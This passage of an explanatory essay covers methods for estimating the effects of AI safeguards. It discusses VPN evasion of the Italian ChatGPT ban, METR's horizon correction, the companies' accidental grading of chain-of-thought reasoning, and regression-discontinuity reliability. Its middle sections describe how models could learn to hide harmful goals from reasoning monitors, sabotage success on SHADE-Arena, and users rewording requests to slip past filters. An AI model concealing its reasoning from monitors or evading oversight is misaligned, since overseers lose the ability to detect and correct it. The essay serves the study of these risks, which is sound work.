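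Some Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured this by applying a variant of synthetic control to daily data from 25 EU countries. They looked at virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52.2 points higher than predicted on Google's 100-point index. Use of Tor bridges was about 9.4% higher than predicted over the week.

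A person who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN still counts as banned in the GitHub data, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their later estimates as a lower bound. That argument is weaker if getting around the ban takes time, which is how their first paper explained the two-day fall in releases. The estimate then includes the effect of time spent evading the ban as well as the effect of losing ChatGPT. To avoid this problem, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and got similar results. However, search data show that interest in VPNs jumped on the first working day, which makes this check less reassuring.

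The two teams also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that productivity fell by 5.2% in projects using languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. Switching to Copilot would produce this pattern, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

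### A changed measuring instrument

All of these designs assume the outcome is measured the same way throughout. On 3 March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, corrected a mistake in how it calculates models' time horizons. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A time horizon measures capability, not harm, but the same problem arises when a chat service changes its detector.

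METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person would need and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which $p$ is one half. The old procedure penalised steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. This tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with little effect on models in between.

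Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new training rule, introduced in March, made a strong model less capable. The model's published horizon is 10 hours in February and 8 hours in April, while a mid-level control model stays at 1 hour. Using difference-in-differences, the analyst would attribute a 20% loss of capability to the rule, even if the drop came entirely from a correction to how horizons are calculated, because subtracting the control's change removes only errors that affect both models equally. With a weak control model, the estimated loss would be even larger, because the correction would raise that model's horizon.

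METR could recalculate every model's horizon because it had kept the results. A chat company can do the same if it stores a sample of old replies and has one grader score them all. This doesn't work when the test itself changes. In January, METR (2026) announced an increase from 170 to 228 tasks and noted that the trend in horizons is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. An old model has no results on tasks it never attempted, so the analyst has to run it again or use only the tasks that both versions of the test share.

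Confidence intervals for time horizons often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% correction falls well within them. The correction still matters for an evaluation because the mistake raised the horizons of strong models as a group, so it would not average out over many models as chance errors tend to.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. This is convenient for an evaluator because two models normally also differ in their training. A tester with access to both could send them the same dangerous and harmless prompts and attribute any consistent difference in the replies to the safeguards.

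The tester could also check the claim that the underlying model is the same by comparing the two versions on tasks that no safeguard should affect, such as translating a recipe. A clear difference in performance would mean that something besides the safeguards differs, which would make the comparison on dangerous prompts unreliable.

Comparing usage data from the two versions would not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the versions have different users. If security firms prefer the version that lets them test for software flaws, its logs will contain more requests that look dangerous, whatever the safeguards do. Difference-in-differences can't remove this difference if each version has had its own safeguards from the start, because there is no earlier period in which the safeguards were the same. The method would become possible if Anthropic later changed the safeguards on only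 one version. The analyst would then need evidence that requests to both versions had followed parallel trends before the change, and a record of which users moved between them.

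## What did the accidental grading of models' reasoning show?

Developers sometimes switch off a safeguard without meaning to. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally broken their own rule against letting graders see a model's written reasoning during training. This created an unplanned experiment, because the rule was in force for only part of the training.

### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

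In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some graders are programs, such as tests of whether code works, and others are language models that read the attempt. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This reasoning often shows when a model is about to cheat on a task, so developers use a second model, the monitor, to check it for misbehaviour.

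OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why developers should not grade a model's reasoning during training. Without such grading, training favours whatever reasoning leads to a good answer and does not penalise what the reasoning contains. If a grader marked down every mention of cheating, the model might stop mentioning it and still cheat.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether it cheated. Their score is

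$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

One test uses impossible coding tasks, so a model that passes the checks must have cheated. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 cheating attempts and does not flag 95 of 100 honest ones, the score is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. Guessing by coin toss would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score zero. The full suite has 13 evaluations, which also cover flattery, bias and sabotage. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a comparison over time needs the same monitor throughout.

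### The two companies' accidents

In May 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several recent models during training. It had found the problem by building a system to detect graders with access to reasoning and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft and wrote an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to this assessment, OpenAI had used the affected grader for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

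An error at Anthropic gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

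Spot checks could have caught the larger error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random examples of what the graders receive. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that all 100 examples would look normal is about one in 4,000. But an earlier error at Anthropic had exposed under 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. A sample of 100 would miss an error that rare at least 99% of the time.

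### OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI went further than Anthropic and tested whether the exposure had done any damage. It made three comparisons, with the grader's access to the reasoning as the treatment.

| Treated | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders that saw the reasoning | Graders that did not | Scores for attempts | Similar |
| Models during the affected training | The same models at other stages | Monitorability score | Roughly constant |
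| GPT-5.4 Instant as first trained | GPT-5.4 Instant, retrained | Monitorability score | No effect found |

Comparing graders is an ordinary experiment, because two graders, one with access to the model's reasoning and one without, can score the same attempt. If access to the reasoning never changed a score, that access could not have trained the model to reason differently.

The comparison over time is a before-and-after design, but monitorability also changes during training for other reasons. In two of OpenAI's large training runs that Guan and colleagues tracked, it rose at the start and then stayed largely steady, apart from a noticeable fall in the middle of one run. So even if the score stayed steady during the affected training, the grading could have done damage that another change offset.

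Retraining gives better evidence because it shows what the model would have been like without the exposure, assuming OpenAI changed nothing else. But OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even for GPT-5.4 Instant, a single rerun can't rule out a small effect, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance.

### The smallest effect that the tests could detect

A null result is evidence only against effects large enough for the outcome measure to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. If the average monitorability score had a standard error of 0.01, OpenAI would probably notice a fall of about 0.03. But a fall of 0.10 in only one of the 13 evaluations would lower their average by less than 0.008, which OpenAI would probably miss.

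Guan and colleagues tested their suite's sensitivity by deliberately damaging monitorability in two smaller models. In one, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict, and the average score fell sharply. In the other, they penalised mentions of three specific topics, including cheating, in the model's reasoning. Scores fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly, perhaps because the topics rarely came up in training. The suite can therefore detect broad damage, but it could easily miss the narrow damage that accidental grading might cause.

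The comparison of graders has a similar limit. OpenAI found that a grader with access and one without agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood Research points out that the two graders without access might plausibly disagree on 3% of attempts. If so, an effect of access on 1% of attempts would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

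Its main concern is rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model's reasoning mentions a harmful goal, such as gaining power, and the grader marks down only those attempts. Over a long training run, the model might stop mentioning the goal without giving it up. The graders' average scores would still be almost identical, and monitorability on the 13 evaluations might not change at all.

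For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all attempts involved would be

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%,$$

or 15 in a million. The review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high, though it would be correct for the 1% effect that a footnote considers. The same footnote guesses that training might have involved ten trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The affected share would then be 1.5 billion tokens with the 1% effect and 150 million with the 0.1% one.

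Redwood Research argues that even such a small share could amount to more training than was used in almost all the published research on how quickly grading damages monitorability. The arithmetic slip weakens this argument as it applies to rare statements, but does not refute it, because the size of the training run is secret. The argument also assumes that an effect one ten-thousandth as strong needs ten thousand times as many attempts to do the same damage. The reviewers know of no strong evidence against this, but say that the companies' own training teams probably know much more about it.

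Searching for the statements directly would also require a large sample. If a model mentions a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 attempts, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no mention. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 attempts.

### Redwood's 80%

Redwood Research's reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. That figure is his judgement, not a statistical estimate, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how a null result can reduce concern about one danger by that much without reducing concern about another.

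Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the accident did serious and widespread damage. The tests would detect such damage 80% of the time, and they give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If they find nothing, the probability of damage becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = 2.3\%.$$

This cuts the probability of damage by about three quarters. But if the damage is limited to rare statements, and the tests flag it only as often as they give false alarms, they would find nothing 95% of the time whether or not the damage exists. Finding nothing would then leave the probability at 10%.

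The review gives a tentative 3% chance that the accident suppressed such statements. Even if it did, according to the review, the reasoning would probably still reveal most harmful actions the model attempted. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence that the model had harmful goals, which is serious if they use that evidence to decide whether a model is safe to release.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately used graders to put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more attempts than the accident had in any released model. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but wants similar experiments on rare statements, which might be more sensitive to grading.

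### Whether an accident is as good as random

The accident avoided one common source of bias. Companies usually introduce safeguards where they expect trouble, but nobody chose these attempts for exposure because of how the models were reasoning. The exposure still wasn't random, because an error in a piece of code affects whichever tasks use that code.

Comparing Mythos Preview's reasoning on office work, which Anthropic's error affected, with its reasoning on ordinary programming would confuse the effect of the accidental grading with differences between the tasks. To correct for those differences, an analyst could use difference-in-differences, subtracting the gap between the same tasks in an earlier, unaffected model. But all the training episodes update the same model, so a habit it learned in office work could spread to programming. The subtraction would then remove part of the effect,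 and if the habit spread completely, the estimate would be zero however large the damage was.

It is also hard to isolate the accident's effect by comparing whole models. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor watches, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly none for earlier models. The accident may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, and one of them, Opus 4.6, had the same error.

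OpenAI's later models raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new architecture, although the safety experts it quoted were more worried about other companies taking the design further. Because several things changed between the models, the fall in monitorability can't be attributed to accidental grading.

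Monitorability can also be low when no grader sees the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one that favoured breaking the task's instructions. Both rewards depended only on the final output. Models trained with the flawed reward broke the instructions in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others, and a monitor reading their reasoning caught only 18% of these violations. The flaws were deliberately severe, so the study doesn't show how much ordinary grading mistakes affect released models. Still, a flawed reward is another possible cause of low monitorability for an analyst to rule out before attributing it to graders seeing the reasoning.

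Companies sometimes train new models on text from older ones, and Anthropic says it did so early in Mythos Preview's training. A new model could therefore inherit reasoning habits from a model whose reasoning was graded, even if its own reasoning never was. This would make it a poor control for measuring the damage from grading.

### Data that could settle the question

OpenAI added several missing details to its account after Redwood Research asked for them. Some claims still rest on evidence the company hasn't shared, and the review says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. The size of the training run is commercially sensitive, but without it nobody outside the company can calculate how much pressure the graders could have applied. OpenAI could give the figure to an independent reviewer in confidence.

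Redwood Research also asks for the average difference between the scores of graders that could see the reasoning and those that couldn't, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. This would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning. The average could be small even if graders heavily penalised a rare statement, so OpenAI would also need to report how often the reasoning mentioned harmful goals at each stage of training and how the graders scored those attempts. Retraining GPT-5.4 Thinking several times without showing graders its reasoning would give the best comparison, but would probably be the most expensive option.

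OpenAI could run a much cheaper test that doesn't depend on finding rare statements. Redwood Research suggests detecting exposed reasoning by changing only the reasoning in an attempt and checking whether the score changes. OpenAI could do this with the affected grader by adding a statement about a harmful goal to the reasoning in a few hundred attempts and leaving everything else the same. If the grader penalises these statements, the test will show it clearly, however rare they were in training. If the scores don't change, Redwood's scenario becomes much less likely. A penalty would not prove that the model had learned to leave such statements out, but it would give OpenAI a strong reason to pay for the retraining.

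If the accident did cause damage, developers may be able to repair it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that strengthens the connection between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability. A company that wants to know what an accident did should save a copy of the affected model before attempting such a repair.

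## How well do these estimates agree with randomised trials?

When a measure has been tested in a randomised trial, researchers can use the trial to check a quasi-experimental method. In a within-study comparison, they estimate an effect from the trial, estimate it again using only the data a quasi-experiment would have had, and treat the difference as the method's bias. *Within study comparisons and risk of bias in international development*, a systematic review, describes this as more direct than the usual comparison of findings across separate studies.

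The chat service could run such a comparison. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to block each user's first request that scores between 0.70 and 0.90. An analyst then leaves out blocked users who scored below 0.80 and unblocked users who scored 0.80 or more, so the remaining data look as if the service had used a fixed cutoff at 0.80. Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff gives the regression discontinuity estimate, and the full data give the trial's estimate at that score. Both estimates contain chance error, so one comparison can show a gap even if the method is unbiased, and judging the method takes many comparisons.

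### Fifteen comparisons at a cutoff

*The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) found over 70 within-study comparisons, 15 of which tested regression discontinuity. The average bias in those 15 was below 0.01 standard deviations of the outcome. The estimated bias in each study was below 0.07 standard deviations, after an adjustment that uses the other studies' results to make each estimate more stable.

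In the first invented filter example, 14% of users later misused the assistant, which gives a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. The filter's true effect was 2.8 points. A bias of 0.01 standard deviations would be about a third of a point, which hardly matters, but a bias of 0.07 would be 2.4 points, enough to hide most of the effect or nearly double it.

Single estimates within the studies varied much more. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average over 15 studies, but this doesn't help a company that has only one estimate. Chaplin and colleagues advise particular caution with samples under 1,100 and with models that assume a specific shape for the relationship between score and outcome.

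The comparisons also leave out designs that never produced an estimate. Chaplin says he had tried regression discontinuity at least twice before this study, and that both attempts failed because treatment differed too little at the cutoff.

### Facebook adverts without the control group

Adjusting for observed differences did much worse in two studies of Facebook advertising. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 trials, and in half of them every adjustment method got the percentage increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three. The methods usually overestimated the adverts' effect, but sometimes badly underestimated it.

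Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials, newer methods and over 5,000 facts about each user. Each trial had a control group that never saw the advert and a test group that could. To imitate a company that had run no trial, they set the control group aside and compared test-group users who saw the advert with those who did not. They used two methods for this comparison. Propensity score matching predicts each user's chance of seeing the advert and compares users with similar chances. Double machine learning predicts both that chance and the outcome.

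The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which adverts raised an outcome among the people who saw them.

| Outcome | Trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the trial's than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five. But it removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome, and about three quarters of the adjusted estimates still differed significantly from the trial's.

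### Known and unknown rules

The most likely reason these two sets of results differ is that an analyst studying a cutoff knows how people came to be treated. In a sharp design, the score alone determines who is treated, so the analyst only has to model how the outcome changes with the score near the cutoff. On Facebook, an auction decided which advert filled each slot, so whether a user saw a particular advert depended on rival bids, the platform's current prediction of whether the user would buy, and how often the user logged in. Active users see more adverts and also buy more online anyway. Platforms typically don't keep the auction-level data, and 5,000 other facts about the user did not make up for its absence. Gordon and colleagues believe the problem lies more in the data than in the models.

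They also cite evidence that knowing the rule helps. Tunuguntla (2021) bid for adverts through a system he had built, so he knew the bidding rule and had detailed data on the bids. His non-experimental estimate matched the trial's.

If a chat service compares users on either side of its filter's 0.80 cutoff, it relies on a known rule for who gets blocked. If it uses the same filter but compares blocked with unblocked users, adjusting for account age and payment details, it is using the approach that failed on Facebook. The analyst also doesn't know the rule when reviewers block requests on their own judgement and record only the decision.

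However, the contrast looks sharper than it is because the two sets of results use different units. Suppose 1% of users would buy a product without the advert, the true lift is 5%, and the estimate is 24%. The estimate is almost five times the true lift, but the error is only 0.19 percentage points, or about 0.02 standard deviations, which would be a small bias in the cutoff studies. Serious misuse is also rare, so a bias that looks negligible in standard deviations could still be larger than a safeguard's whole effect.

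Neither set of results says anything about difference-in-differences or synthetic controls.

### How many more users a cutoff needs

Good agreement on average also requires enough data. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021) say in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* that the design often needs a sample "orders of magnitude larger" than an experiment does for the same accuracy. They give no fixed multiple because it depends on how many cases lie near the cutoff and how far the analyst can trust a straight line to fit the data.

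A simple case shows where the extra users go. Let $n$ users lie on one side of the cutoff within the bandwidth $h$, spread evenly, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of their outcomes around a straight line. With $\bar d$ for their average distance from the cutoff and $s_d^2$ for the variance of those distances, the variance of the line's height at the cutoff is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{s_d^2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{h^2/4}{h^2/12}\right) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

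The average outcome of $n$ users in one arm of a trial has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. To match that precision, the discontinuity design needs four times as many users within the bandwidth, or 4.8 times as many with the triangular kernel. It also can't use anyone outside the bandwidth, so if a tenth of all users fall inside, the design with the triangular kernel needs 48 times as many users in total as the trial.

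The trial in the first example needed about 7,400 users. On these assumptions, and if the effect at the cutoff equals the average effect, a sharp design would need about 355,000. If only 1% of users scored near the cutoff, it would need 3.6 million. A fuzzy design in which the cutoff changes the chance of a block by 80 percentage points would need about 1.6 times as many users as a sharp design. A large chat service could reach these sample sizes for common kinds of misuse.

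### Researchers have a cutoff too

Journals conventionally call a result statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Researchers who want to publish have a motive, and some freedom, to get their results above that threshold. Counting published results on each side of 1.96 is in effect a density test applied to researchers.

*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined over 21,000 tests from 25 economics journals. Among results within about 10% of the threshold for statistical significance, significant ones outnumbered insignificant ones by 25% for difference-in-differences and by 3% for regression discontinuity. For randomised trials, significant results were in the minority. The worst method overall was instrumental variables, which relies on something that changes who is treated but affects the outcome in no other way. About 16% of its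 insignificant results seemed to be missing, compared with 1.5% for trials. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for field and journal, difference-in-differences no longer differed significantly from trials.

Regression discontinuity does well in this sample, but the sample excluded fuzzy designs that use instrumental variables, and evaluating a chat filter would probably require one. The method does poorly in political science. Stommes and colleagues collected 45 regression discontinuity studies from three leading journals and found 9 main results just above the threshold for statistical significance and 3 just below it. With a slightly wider window, the counts were 14 and 5, a split that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

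Stommes and colleagues then tested whether researchers had reached significance by trying different bandwidths. If so, the surplus should have been smaller in studies that let software choose the bandwidth, but it was larger. When they reanalysed 25 of the studies with one standard method, the estimates stayed much the same but the standard errors grew, so many results had looked more certain than they were. They suspect that the surplus comes mainly from small samples combined with a preference for publishing significant results.

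That combination exaggerates effects even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a filter lowers misuse by 2 percentage points and each study's standard error is also 2 points. Only estimates of at least 3.92 points are significant, so if journals publish only those, every published estimate is at least about double the true effect. In the political science data, only 22% of analyses had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the studies used elections, which are few, and this may explain why the problem appears smaller in economics. Studies of chat users could resemble the economics papers in this respect, but studies of frontier models have even fewer cases than studies of elections.

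Even when software chooses the bandwidth, the analyst must still choose the outcome, the follow-up period and which users to study. A chat service could measure whether users send another flagged request, how many they send, how dangerous the worst one is, or how soon the next one comes. It could follow them for 7, 14 or 28 days, and study new users, repeat offenders or everyone. These choices allow 36 analyses with a single bandwidth. If the filter did nothing and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 84%. Real analyses overlap, which lowers the figure, but an analyst who reports only the most significant result will still often find an effect that isn't there. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds choices specific to AI research, such as the model's settings and the wording of prompts.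 A service that has a language model grade later requests could change its result by rewording the grader's instructions.

### Comparisons without an adversary

People who saw Facebook's adverts weren't trying to get past a safeguard. In the cutoff studies, Chaplin and colleagues found no clear sign of extra bias in papers that hadn't considered manipulation, and they suggest that manipulation may have been uncommon there. In a comparison like the chat example, where the analyst draws the cutoff afterwards, nobody can adjust their score to land on one side of it. The small average bias is therefore good evidence that fitting lines near a cutoff works when people don't manipulate their scores, but much weaker evidence that it works for filters people try to evade. When 100 determined users reworded their requests in the earlier example, the false benefit was 12.9 percentage points, or about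 0.27 standard deviations, almost four times the 0.07 in the cutoff studies.

A machine-learning system chose who saw each Facebook advert, so those studies show how hard it is to correct for an algorithm's choices afterwards. Data from the Japanese trial of warnings on Pigg Party might allow a closer test for safeguards, because the trial limited each group to 200 players a day. On days when more than 200 qualified, analysts could compare warned players near the bottom of the list with unwarned players who narrowly missed it, then check the result against similarly ranked players in the control group. Players who missed the list one day could be warned the next, so this would be a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

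To find out how much evasion matters, a service needs a real cutoff that users have had time to learn. It could randomly give half its users a fixed cutoff of 0.80 and, for the other half, toss a coin whenever a first request scores between 0.78 and 0.82. If the discontinuity estimate from the fixed half diverged from the coin-toss estimate over several months, sorting would be a likely cause. The service could then test whether using only first requests removes the difference. For safeguards applied in training, single reruns such as the retraining of GPT-5.4 Instant are too few to serve as a trial, so these comparisons would have to use small models.

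### What a credible study should disclose

CLEAR, the US Labor Department clearinghouse, asks researchers who use discontinuity designs to state who chose the cutoff, who did the scoring, and whether the people being assessed knew the cutoff. It thinks labour studies are unlikely to meet all the conditions for its top rating, partly because they rarely meet its standard on people who drop out of the data.

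Registering a study in advance is not enough to prevent selective reporting. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, found that registrations of economics trials often lack a plan detailed enough to constrain the researchers. In another version of the paper, signs of selective reporting did not differ meaningfully between registered and unregistered trials, but were significantly weaker in registered trials with a complete analysis plan. Quasi-experiments pose a further problem because the company usually holds the data before anyone writes the plan. It can avoid this by registering a plan for the next quarter's logs.

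A study of an AI safeguard should report at least the following:

- The assignment rule, including exemptions, changes of version and anything else the score triggers.
- Who set the cutoff, who knew it and from what date, and who could alter a score.
- The distribution of scores around the cutoff, with a density test and the number of cases on each side.
- Every placebo test the analysts ran, including those that failed.
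- The smallest effect the study had a good chance of detecting, in the same units as the result.
- A plan registered before the analysts saw any outcomes, naming the main outcome, the follow-up period, the group of users and the method for choosing the bandwidth, with a list of later departures from it.
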